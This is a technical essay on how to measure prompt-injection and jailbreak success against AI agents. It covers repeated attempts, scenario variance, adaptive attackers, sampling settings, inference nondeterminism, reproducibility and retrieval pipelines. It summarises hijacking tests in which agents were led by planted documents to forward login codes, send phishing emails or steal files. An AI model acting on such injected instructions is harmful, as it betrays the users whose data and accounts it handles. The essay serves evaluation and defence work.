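CAISI's test with 25 attempts shows that an attack's chance of success can vary widely between scenarios. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from January 2025, updated that December, describes the test. CAISI used AgentDojo, a public framework from ETH Zurich that simulates four settings for an agent: an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack messaging account and a bank. Each scenario includes an indirect injection meant to divert the agent from a user's task, and CAISI counts a hijack if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

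The agent ran on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which at the time resisted hijacking better than most models. CAISI looked closely at five attack tasks. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger. The others were to run a malicious script, forward a login code, send personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was meeting that day, and steal and delete the user's largest files before demanding a ransom.

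CAISI's attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average with a single attempt, and 80% of the time with 25 attempts. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate with 25 attempts would have been practically 100%, because 25 failures in a row would have happened less than once in a billion series. Some of the attacks must therefore have had a far lower chance than the average. For example, both rates would result if a fifth of the attacks never succeeded and the rest succeeded 71% of the time on each attempt.

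The real spread was probably less tidy. A Beta distribution that matches both averages has an intraclass correlation of about 0.7, close to the highest value that Mustahsan and colleagues found for ordinary agent tasks. This is a rough estimate from five tasks and one old model, but it suggests that testing new scenarios is a better way to measure an average hijacking rate than repeating the same ones.

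The average also didn't show which attacks worked. The file theft rarely succeeded but would have done great damage, while the malicious script was dangerous and often succeeded. For this reason, CAISI recommends reporting each task separately.

### The same gap in newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations old, but later tests show a similar gap between one attempt and many. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives results from a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The last column below gives the result expected if every attempt had the same chance of success as the first.

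| Model and test | First attempt | After more attempts | With one shared probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI | 57% | 80% after 25 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
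| Claude Opus 5, newer Gray Swan | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

If repeats are independent, the last column is an upper limit, because any differences between scenarios reduce the share that breaks. Every observed figure is below it. The gap for Opus 4.5 is small after ten attempts and large after 100, so a short series can make it seem reasonable to assume that all scenarios have the same probability of breaking on each attempt. In the Gray Swan tests, successive attempts may use different attacks, so the results also reflect differences between attacks.

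Anthropic also gives results for Shade, the automated attacker, which made 200 attempts in each scenario. Against Opus 5 in 14 computer-use scenarios, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, or about 15 out of 2,800. All of them came from a single scenario, where the rate was about 7.5%. If the successes had been spread at random, about nine of the 14 scenarios would have had at least one. In the coding tests, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and 13 of 40 scenarios had at least one success, compared with about 27 expected from a random spread.

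The success rate per attempt and the number of broken scenarios can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added a filter that checks tool results for injections, the share of attack attempts that succeeded in coding tests of another model, Mythos 5, fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from eight to 11. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. In a computer-use test of Opus 5, the attack success rate was 0.39% without the same kind of filter and 0.43% with it. Anthropic notes that the difference is one success in 2,800 attempts and cannot be distinguished from noise.

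Attack success rates also vary greatly with the configuration. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but most attackers with 200 attempts at its graphical interface would have succeeded. Few developers publish enough to allow such comparisons. In a table that VentureBeat compiled in mid-2026, only Anthropic reported injection results at more than one attempt count, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5.

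### A separate success rate for each attack

An average success rate over attacks can obscure as much variation as an average over scenarios. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, measured how much success rates varied between attacks. The team, mostly from Fuel iX, a TELUS Digital product, used GPT-4o at a temperature of 1 to write 384 different attacks on a simulated application, play the target and judge the results. They ran each attack 50 times, word for word and with no earlier conversation, for a total of 19,200 trials.

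Many of the attacks had success rates near zero, and a smaller group had much higher rates. A single trial is a poor way to tell the two groups apart. An attack that works 20% of the time will usually fail its only trial and appear ineffective, while about one in fifty attacks with a 2% success rate will succeed and appear effective.

Freenor and colleagues tested whether repeating each attack was worthwhile. They used the results to improve the instructions for the model that writes the attacks, once with success rates from 50 trials per attack and once with a single success or failure per attack. Both sets of revised instructions produced better attacks than the original, but the set based on 50 trials brought a larger improvement. Some pairs of attacks with similar meanings had very different success rates, which supports the rule that rewording an attack creates a new scenario.

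The team chose 384 attacks using the usual formula for a margin of error of five percentage points at 95% confidence. They chose 50 repeats mainly to limit the cost, and report that further repeats barely changed the estimates. Fifty trials leave a margin of about 14 points for an attack that works half the time, and an attack that fails all 50 could have a success probability of nearly 6%. The study therefore measures the overall shape of the distribution better than the rate of any one attack. GPT-4o may also judge its own output differently from other models' output, and the experiment had no second target or judge to check this.

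A small experiment in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) compares resending one injection with trying new ones of the same kind. The target, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, followed the most effective kind of injection about 50% of the time. Ten independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once 99.9% of the time. For an attacker who resends the same text ten times, the estimate falls to 93.6%, with an interval from 82% to 99%, because some texts work less well than others. The experiment ran each text only twice, which is too few runs to measure the difference precisely.

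### Comparing like with like

Suppose one supplier reports that 5% of single attacks succeed against its email assistant, and another reports that 12% succeed within ten attempts. The second assistant may be safer, because its average single-attempt success rate could be as low as 1.3% if all the scenarios are equally vulnerable. But that rate could also be as high as 12%, if the attack always succeeds in 12% of the scenarios and never in the rest.

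Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate estimates its quantity accurately. They compare a breach of the first condition to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for a new treatment and three-year survival for the old one. More patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be unfair.

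To make clear what is being measured, a tester has to state the attacker's goals, how the tests sample those goals, and what counts as success. The tester must also state what the attacker may do, including how many attempts are allowed and whether the attacker can see the results, and how several attempts at one goal combine into a single success or failure.

The comparison of 89% with 31% fails on that last point. The 89% came from the best of 392 responses to each request, eight at each of 49 sampling settings. The rival method, greedy coordinate gradient, altered each request 500 times in succession, but the test used only one response to the final version. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would take the best result from 392 of those 500 versions.

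They also reran part of the experiment to find out where the high figure came from. They used two Llama 2 chat models with the same 100 harmful requests and 49 settings, and collected 49 responses to each request at each setting, or 240,100 per model. At nearly all the settings, about 20% of responses succeeded. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose considerably as the settings made the output more varied. Many requests became less likely to succeed on a single try, while others went from almost no chance to a small one, so the average stayed level. A small chance on each try is often enough to produce at least one success in 49.

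Repeating a plain request can work about as well as much more elaborate attacks. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, giving each method about 50 tries per request. Their baseline, the plain request with no jailbreak, got only one try and succeeded 31% of the time against Llama 2 7B. Chouldechova and colleagues later sent the same 160 plain requests to that model 50 times each, at a very high temperature of 2, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In the original study, the best jailbreak had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%.

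The 83% and 88% figures come from different judges, so the five-point difference means little. Llama 2 is an old model, and simple repetition may work less well on current ones. The experiment still shows that a new attack method needs to be compared with a baseline that gets the same number of attempts. Without one, readers cannot tell how much of the success comes from the method.

Some of the requests were also poor tests of safety. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activities, and judged that one clearly did, seven were borderline and two clearly did not. A model that answers a permitted question raises the success rate without doing anything wrong, and repeating the question makes it more likely that the model will answer at least once. The equivalent mistake in the email scenario would be to count a message as a successful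 attack when the employee had asked the assistant to send it.

### Fixed and adapted attacks

The repeated attacks described so far were mostly written in advance, but a determined attacker can study the target and write new ones. CAISI tested this with red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute, who developed attacks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet using a random sample of user tasks from AgentDojo's office workspace. CAISI then tried the attacks on workspace tasks that the red-teamers had not used.

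The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, but the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so the red-teamers had evidently found weaknesses in the agent that did not depend on particular tasks.

The increase in success rate from adapting an attack can mislead when the adapted attack also gets more attempts. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,024 tasks, starting from injections that attackers had placed on real websites. Each original injection had one attempt. If it failed, an automated attacker revised it using feedback from the target, up to a total of 64 attempts. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, and the adapted ones on 30.66% to 95.41%.

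The original rates set an upper limit on what repetition without revision could have achieved. The figures for four of the targets follow.

| Target | Original injection, one attempt | Most that 64 unrevised repeats would give | Adapted, up to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 27% | 65% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 31% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 73% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93% | 94% |

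Repetition alone cannot explain the results for GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2. GPT-5.5's rate of 0.5% comes from about five successes, but even the upper end of its confidence interval would raise the limit on what repetition could achieve to only 52%. For the other two models, the published figures are not enough to separate the effects of repetition and adaptation. Repetition would reach the limit only if all tasks were equally vulnerable, which is unlikely given the results from CAISI and Anthropic, so adaptation probably helped there too. A control group with 64 attempts at each original injection would have measured how much adaptation contributed.

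The strength of the attacker matters as much as the number of attempts. In the Google DeepMind report *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues used groups of AI agents to search for injections in 100 scenarios. With any of three smaller Gemini models as the attacker, the search broke none of the scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries, which gives an upper bound of about 3% on the success rate. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, it broke 13 scenarios within 150 queries and 34 within the full budget of 320.

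The 3% bound held for the smaller attackers but was badly wrong for the larger one. The number of queries was the same, so extra attempts cannot explain the increase. Kurakin and colleagues turned off the protective filters that normally surround the Gemini models, so the rates apply to the models alone. Their search stopped at the first successful query, so the results do not show how reliably each successful injection works.

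An adaptive attack may also fail because it never gets a first success to learn from. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a defence against prompt injection, tried an existing attack that learns from its successes, but the attack had none against most combinations of model and defence. The paper does not count these runs as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks. A tester can make such a failure more informative by first showing that the same attacker, with the same budget, succeeds against an undefended system.

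For attacks that involve a search, a report should also define what counts as one attempt. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, each of the *N* attempts is a complete new search followed by a test of the result. In their experiment, Kurakin and colleagues count each query to the target as an attempt. One attempt in the first sense may include a great many in the second, so a graph that put both on one axis would be meaningless.

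### Automated testers vary too

When the attacker is itself a language model, its performance also varies from run to run. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran four models as automated penetration testers, 100 times each. The target was a server deliberately set up with three known weaknesses: a shop website vulnerable to SQL injection, a remote login with a weak password, and a file service open to anyone. Each run lasted up to 25 steps. At each step, the model proposed a command, and the surrounding software ran it and returned the output.

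| Model | Runs that exploited all three services | Runs that exploited at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 69 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | 79 |

All three weaknesses were present in every run, yet Qwen missed at least one in 75 of 100 runs, often because it marked the job complete too early. A clean report on one service from a single run of such a tester is therefore weak evidence that the service is secure. If its runs are independent, Qwen would need 11 of them for a 95% chance of at least one complete result. The ranking also depends on the success rule, with GPT-4o-mini third if a run has to exploit every service and first if one is enough.

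Claude's 61% success rate counts 39 runs that server errors cut short as failures. Anthropic's servers were overloaded during the runs and rejected 91 of 1,135 requests. All 61 uninterrupted runs succeeded, so the rate is 100% if the interrupted runs are left out. The 61% rate describes an attacker using that service on that night, but the 100% rate is more informative about the model. Leaving out the interrupted runs is reasonable only if the errors had nothing to do with what the model was doing. The evidence for that is good, since every rejection carried the same overload message and arrived within about half a second, before the model could have responded.

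An earlier draft of the study counted these errors as safety refusals by Claude and reported a refusal rate of 42%. Erdem found the mistake by checking the full logs, and could not have found it from a table that recorded only success or failure.

The overload also broke a condition of the binomial model. The attack on the shop's database succeeded in 84% of Claude's first 50 runs but only 54% of its last 50. The order of the runs can reveal a change like this, which the overall rate hides. A database attack tool also kept saved results between runs, so 398 of the 400 runs did not start completely clean. Erdem estimates that this saved some time but did not affect the number of steps.

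The differences between the four models are harder to interpret than the variation within each one. Claude ran at a temperature of 1 because the software did not set one, while the others ran at 0.3. Qwen received its whole history, while the others received only the opening instructions and the last few exchanges. When a model got stuck, the software prompted it to move on, which probably raised some of the success rates. Erdem recommends at least 30 runs of each model against each target, which gives a margin of error of 17 or 18 percentage points for a success rate near 50%. That is enough to detect large differences, but Erdem suggests closer to 100 runs for medium ones.

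### From a test rate to the risk in use

Laboratory success rates usually come from runs in which the agent reads the attack. Anthropic selected the environments for its browser tests so that the agent always would, and Kurakin and colleagues placed each injection in a tool result that the agent was about to process. This avoids wasted trials, but a company also needs to know how often its own agent would come across an attack, which these experiments can't measure. Suppose they show that an injection works 10% of the time once the email assistant opens the planted document. If the assistant opens that document in one request out of 50, the file leaks in 0.2% of requests.

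Anthropic notes that its automated attackers practise on the test scenarios and get many attempts, whereas most outside attackers do not know the details of the system and risk detection each time they try. These differences would make laboratory success rates higher than those of real attackers, but the laboratory rates would be too low if an attacker had a better model or more patience than the tester. The injections that Chen and colleagues collected from real websites are better evidence of what attackers are doing now, although attackers can change their methods once a defence stops the old ones.

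Deployed products often have safeguards that the experiments leave out. In Anthropic's browser tests, professional red-teamers' attacks succeeded in 3.7% of attempts against Opus 5 without safeguards. With the strongest set of safeguards turned on, none of 1,290 attempts succeeded, across 129 environments with ten attempts each. If those environments were a random sample of similar ones, the result would support a claim that ten such attempts would produce a successful attack in fewer than about 2.3% of similar environments. For any single environment, ten failed attempts are still consistent with a success probability of up to 26% per attempt.

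A product may use different models for different responses. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that a safety filter can pass a request to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that its injection tests include this step. The resulting rate covers the filter and both models together, so a customer who uses the newer model without the filter would need a separate test.

A success rate also does not measure how much damage an attack does. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, adapted attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on 41% of tasks where the attacker only wanted to change the agent's answer, but on 8% of those where the agent had to change something in an application. The overall rate of 31% depends on the proportion of each kind of task in the test. A company whose agent can only answer questions would have a different mix from one whose agent can make payments.

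## Experiments on settings, model versions and hardware

A tester who repeats an experiment may use different sampling settings, a later version of the software or a busier server. Any of these can change the result, and some of them are outside the tester's control.

### How temperature changes an attack's chances

Suppose an attacker has five planted documents for the email assistant. After reading one, the model chooses between a token that begins a summary and a token that begins the sending call, and this choice decides the trial. For one document, the sending token scores 1 point higher than the summary token. For the other four, it scores 4 points lower. With only two options, the softmax formula gives the sending token a probability of

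*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*/*T*))

where *d* is its score minus the score of the summary token.

| Temperature | *p* for the strong document | *p* for each of the other four | Average over all five | Documents that succeed within 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.03% | 18% | 21% |
| 1 | 73% | 1.8% | 16% | 68% |
| 2 | 62% | 12% | 22% | over 99% |

Raising the temperature makes the strong document less reliable but gives the other four some chance of success, so the average success rate hardly changes. Someone with 50 attempts benefits greatly from that chance, because at a temperature of 1, a 1.8% probability of success per attempt gives a probability of about 60% of succeeding at least once.

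Top-p can remove the randomness that temperature introduces. At a temperature of 1, the summary token has a probability of 98.2% for each of the four weaker documents, so a top-p of 0.95 leaves it as the only option. At a temperature of 2, its probability falls to 88% and both tokens remain possible, provided the software applies temperature before top-p, as most does. A top-k of 1 always selects the summary token, as a temperature of zero would.

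The seed determines which random numbers a trial uses, without changing any of these probabilities. On a perfectly repeatable system, a tester who used the same seed for every trial would get the same result every time. Using a new seed for each trial gives a proper sample, and recording each seed lets the tester repeat any trial.

### Two findings about temperature

Published experiments seem to disagree about whether the target's temperature matters. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four jailbreak methods on five open-weight models at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. Their results gave little support to their starting view that success rates are sensitive to temperature. Changing the target's temperature during evaluation moved the rates by at most 18 percentage points, in no consistent direction, and did not change the ranking of the attacks. Changing it during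 attack development produced a steady increase only for the largest target, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, again by at most 18 points. They conclude that reporting the target's temperature is good practice but secondary.

In the resampling experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues, by contrast, raising the temperature barely changed single-attempt success at most settings but increased success within 49 attempts, much as in the example of the five documents. The experiment repeated the set-up of Huang and colleagues, who had reported that some sampling settings make models more vulnerable. The single-attempt results partly contradict that finding.

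Most of the disagreement comes from how the studies measure success. Monteuuis and colleagues count a success when the judge returns a harmful verdict a required number of times in a row. With the judge's temperature at zero, requiring ten verdicts gave exactly the same success rate as requiring one. The judge must have been rereading a single response, because verdicts on ten fresh responses from the target would almost certainly have differed in some cases. Their rates therefore describe one attempt on the target. Chouldechova and colleagues also found that temperature, over the same range, had little effect on the success of one attempt.

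One of the four jailbreak methods tries up to 10,000 altered versions of a request until one works. These alterations make the attempts differ even at temperature zero, so raising the temperature probably adds less variety. Chouldechova and colleagues instead repeated plain requests, so the responses could vary only through sampling.

The two teams also used different models and temperature ranges. Chouldechova and colleagues tested the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 at temperatures up to 2. The other team used newer models and stopped at 1. Some of its attacks already succeeded so often (one reached 96%) that a higher temperature could not raise the rate much.

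Sample size makes the null result harder to interpret. Chouldechova and colleagues had 4,900 responses at each setting, all from the same 100 requests. Monteuuis and colleagues report ten evaluation prompts in their main text but 1,000 in an appendix, with five runs of each attack in both cases. If there were ten prompts, each rate rests on 50 results. Two rates near 50% can then easily differ by 20 points by chance, and the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. With 1,000 prompts, each rate would rest on 5,000 results, and a difference of 18 points would be real and large enough to matter.

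The evidence supports treating temperature as secondary when ranking jailbreaks by their success on one attempt. Reports of absolute rates still need to state the temperature, because a difference of 18 points can turn a 40% rate into 58%. The need is even greater for reports of success within *k* attempts. Neither experiment shows how temperature affects repeated injections against a current agent.

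### Rounding, batches and caches

At temperature zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so any variation must come from the scores or the surrounding system. Computers store the scores with a limited number of digits and round after each step of the calculation. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,230. The exact answer, 1,234, rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 again changes nothing. If the computer adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1,238 rounds to 1,240. A model's scores come from a vast number of such sums, so when two tokens have almost the same score, the order of addition can determine which one scores higher.

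Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He, argues that parallel processing on graphics processors (GPUs) is not the main reason a model's output varies between runs. Many people blame it because GPU cores can finish their work in an unpredictable order. He repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time. Kernels, the small GPU programs that compute a model's output, generally produce the same result when their input is the same.

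A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the number of requests in the batch affects how the kernels split up their sums. One user's output can therefore depend on how busy the server is, even though no information passes between users. The server gives the same outputs when the whole batch is the same, but users see only their own requests and can't tell whether the rest of the batch has changed.

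To measure the effect, He asked a large Qwen3 model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The choice of birthplace is harmless, but an attack's success could depend on similar variation between runs. If an injection worked only in the eight rarer runs, a tester would have an 85% chance of seeing no successes in 20 trials. Setting the temperature to zero therefore doesn't justify running a scenario only once.

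*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines requests sent one at a time, so that no other user's request can share the batch. Answers can still change when the server reuses stored calculations for the opening part of a prompt, because the model then processes fewer tokens in one pass. This could systematically affect a series of security trials, since the first would process the whole prompt and the later ones would reuse part of it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU version can change a model's responses. The problem is worst for reasoning models, in which an early rounding difference can grow into a different chain of thought.

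Outsiders can see only the combined effect on a commercial service. In an appendix, Monteuuis and colleagues report sending 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at temperature zero. The prompts covered facts, arithmetic, programming, creative writing and reasoning. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Haiku 4.5 (197 of 200 responses) and 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6 (117 of 200), and repeatability also depended on the prompt. Temperature zero therefore doesn't guarantee identical text from this service, but the test can't separate batching from caching or any other cause. It also counts any change of wording as a mismatch, so it doesn't estimate how often an agent's actions would change.

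### The price of identical outputs

Thinking Machines Lab removed the batch effect by writing kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property known as batch invariance. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but generation was slower. A smaller Qwen3 model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short outputs with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels and 42 seconds with an improved version.

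SGLang, a widely used program for running models on servers, soon adopted the approach, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes. Later work has tried to reduce the slowdown. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for repeatable output slows every request in the same batch; in one measurement, throughput fell by 56%. Its method keeps the fast kernels, checks the tokens afterwards and rolls back when they don't match. *CoRun* (2026) pads the batches to a fixed shape.

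The most recent of these systems runs at close to normal speed. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Detent* that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant and that the variation comes from how the server chooses among them. Fixing that choice in advance raised the time per output token to 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard figure. The repeatable modes built into SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

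The same team measured how much the load matters when it isn't held constant by giving two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature zero under three loads: eight problems at a time, 64 at a time and all at once.

| Model | Problems where the text changed | Problems where the answer changed | Accuracy at the three loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 | 33 | 93.7%, 93.9%, 94.0% |
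| Llama-3.1-70B | 484 | 16 | 94.7%, 94.9%, 94.6% |

The load changed Qwen's text on 60% of the problems and its final answer on 2.5%, but accuracy moved by only 0.3 points because the changed answers largely cancelled out. In a security test, one scenario could similarly go from failure to success on a busier server while the average over many scenarios stayed the same.

Rates are less stable when the software changes. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which switching only the serving software changed benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. None of these experiments involved an attacker, so they don't show how much an attack success rate would change.

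### The settings that testers can still choose

On some of the newest models, testers can no longer choose the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that some values cause an error. The sampling settings it covers do not include a seed. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* gives the exact limits on Amazon's service. The temperature must be 1.0 or unset, so testers could not run the ten-repeat test at temperature zero on that model there. Top-k is unavailable, and top-p must be unset or at least 0.99 and below 1, so it can remove only tokens whose probabilities add up to 1% or less.

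Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes a seed setting. With a fixed seed, the service makes only a "best effort" to return the same response to a repeated request, and by default it picks a random seed. A later version of the page recommends starting at a temperature of 1.0 and describes responses at zero as mostly deterministic, though a small amount of variation is still possible.

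A setting may also fail to reach the model. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, lists temperature, top-p and top-k as ignored for Claude Sonnet 5 in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. Agno's *honor temperature 0 on claude for deterministic output*, a note on a change to a toolkit for building agents, describes a bug that treated a temperature of zero as unset, so the model ran at a default near 1.0. A tester using the earlier version could have blamed rounding for variation that came from ordinary sampling. The values that reached the model therefore matter more than those in the tester's script.

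Reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers or acts, is the main control left on such models. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 has five effort levels and its reasoning can't be switched off. Its default level is high, while the default for Claude Opus 5.5 is medium. A tester who compares the two models at their default effort levels is therefore also comparing high effort with medium. Docker's documentation lists six levels for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, from "none" to "max".

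Effort can affect an agent's actions as well as its answers. Anthropic notes that at lower levels Claude tends to make fewer tool calls and to act without a preamble. This might make the email assistant safer, because it opens fewer documents and never reaches the planted one, or less safe, because it opens the document and follows the instruction with less thought. A rate measured at one level may not hold at another, so the trials should use the same level as the deployed product.

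### Fixed model names on changing software

Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that each model identifier refers to one fixed snapshot, and that an updated model gets a new identifier. Since the 4.6 generation, identifiers no longer include a date, but they are just as fixed. For some older models, Anthropic also accepts a shorter alias that points to the latest dated snapshot, so a test script that uses an alias can switch models without any edit.

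The software around a fixed model can still change. Anthropic says it may update the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic under the same model identifier. It describes the resulting differences as occasional and minor, and says an infrastructure update is the most likely cause when a previously stable model behaves unexpectedly. Differences that are minor for ordinary users could still matter in a security test. For example, a stricter classifier might block most of the attacks while leaving nearly all ordinary requests untouched.

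Testers can't see such an update directly, but they can look for its effects, for example by repeating a small set of control scenarios at intervals. Using an attack with a middling success rate lets a change in either direction show. When comparing two configurations, a tester can alternate between them from trial to trial instead of finishing one series before starting the other. An update or a change in load halfway through would then affect both about equally.

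A refused request can also go to a different model, as with Claude Fable 5.1. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic makes this optional for developers, with Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5 as the fallback.

### Replaying, rerunning and reproducing a rate

People use the word "reproducible" for three different achievements, which need different records and support different claims.

| What the tester does | What has to stay the same | What agreement supports |
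|---|---|---|
| Replays a stored output | The transcript and the success rule | The recorded failure took place and counts as a success for the attacker |
| Reruns the same configuration | Model version, settings, prompts, data and tools; for identical text, also the seed, serving software and hardware | An explanation of why this particular run went as it did |
| Repeats the series and compares the rates | The scenarios, configuration, judge and number of attempts | The attack succeeds about this often |

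A reviewer can replay a recorded trial without running the model. For the email assistant, the reviewer reads the stored transcript, applies the success rule to the call that sends the email, and passes that call to a test copy of the mail software to confirm that the file would be sent. If the record is genuine and complete, this is enough to support a claim that the failure can happen.

An exact rerun is most useful for finding causes. On a repeatable server, an engineer can keep the seed, remove the planted document and see whether the sending call disappears. Exact reruns are possible even with sampling. Xin and colleagues generated 512 outputs at a temperature of 1 with fixed seeds, then reran them in different batches, and every output matched exactly. In SGLang's own repeatable mode, by contrast, seeded outputs changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used greedy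 decoding or top-p.

Outsiders can rarely check a result this way, though. Detent's outputs match only within one deployment, so a second laboratory with different equipment may get different text. On a commercial service, the tester doesn't control the batch. Even continuing a stored conversation can be difficult. Anthropic ties Claude Fable 5.2's recorded reasoning to the account that produced it or to a linked one. If an outside reviewer sends the conversation from an unlinked account, the service removes the reasoning and the request still succeeds. The reviewer then starts from a different state, and may not notice unless they turn on an optional report of what the service removed.

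Exact repetition also does not measure how often an attack works. If a repeatable server gives the same output at temperature zero 1,000 times, the observed rate can only be 0% or 100%. The rate on the deployed system, where load changes, may be somewhere in between. To claim that an attack succeeds 30% of the time, or that a fix has reduced the rate, a tester needs fresh trials and a rate that can be reproduced in a second series. The mathematics results suggest that rates can be reproduced even when identical text cannot, since accuracy hardly changed although most of Qwen's outputs did.

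Two series can be compatible even if the second success rate falls outside the first series' 95% interval. Both rates contain chance error, so even if nothing has changed, a second series of the same size lands inside that interval only about 83% of the time. Suppose the first series has six successes in 20 trials (30%, with a Wilson interval from 15% to 52%) and the second has 11 (55%). The second rate is outside the interval, but the difference of 25 points has a margin of error of about 30 points, so the results are compatible with no change and also with a large one. With 200 trials in each series and the same two rates, the margin would be about 9 points and the change would be clear.

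Security claims rarely depend on reproducing identical text. One verified transcript is enough to show that a failure is possible. Claims about how often a failure occurs, how systems compare or whether a fix works need a rate that others can reproduce within its margin of error. Rates measured on a hosted model can be reproduced only until the model is retired, and each of Anthropic's model identifiers has a retirement schedule. After that, reviewers can examine only the stored transcripts.

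## Experiments on systems that retrieve documents

The planted document has no effect on the email assistant unless the assistant's search finds it and passes it to the model. In a deployed product, a trial can fail because the search returned other documents, which is no evidence of how the model would have responded to the attack.

### From the shared folder to the model

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a store of documents and adds the best matches to the model's input. A planted document can be left out at any step.

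| Step | What the system does | How the planted document can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Cuts each document into passages of limited length | A cut separates the instruction from the text that matches the request |
| Indexing | Stores word counts for each passage, or an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) | The software skips the file or has not reached it yet |
| Query | Turns the employee's request into a search, often in new words | The new wording matches the document less well |
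| Ranking | Scores the passages against the query | Other passages score higher |
| Reranking (optional) | Rescores the best candidates with a slower, more careful model | The second model moves the passage down |
| Selection | Places the top few passages before the model, along with the request | The passage misses the cut-off |

Splitting documents into passages and rewording questions can greatly weaken an attack. In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that cut documents into passages of 128 tokens and passed on the best three. Researchers had mostly tested earlier attacks on very short documents, and those attacks did much worse on this system. Their success rates fell by a further 40–50% when users reworded the question, while the success rate of an attack trained to withstand both splitting and rewording fell by only 7%. A company that tested its system with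 the older attacks could therefore overestimate its safety.

The evidence on reranking seems contradictory. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* that a reranker cut one attack's success rate from 72.6% to 34.8% and another's from 85.8% to 3.0%. Hu and colleagues saw little effect. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Can It Reach the Generator?* that adding a reranker raised attack success by an average of 16.5 percentage points.

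The three rerankers differed in type and function. The first was a small specialised model, trained on ordinary documents, that chose which candidates to pass on. The second seems mainly to have reordered passages that the model would read anyway. The third was a general-purpose language model, which an instruction in a document can influence. A report that mentions only "a reranker" therefore omits the most important details, which are the kind of reranker and what it did.

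### Two probabilities in one success rate

The chance that an attack through a document succeeds is the product of two probabilities:

*P*(success) = *P*(document reaches the model) × *P*(model acts on it, given that it arrives)

The equation is exact if the attack cannot succeed any other way and the tester estimates the second probability only from trials in which the document reached the model.

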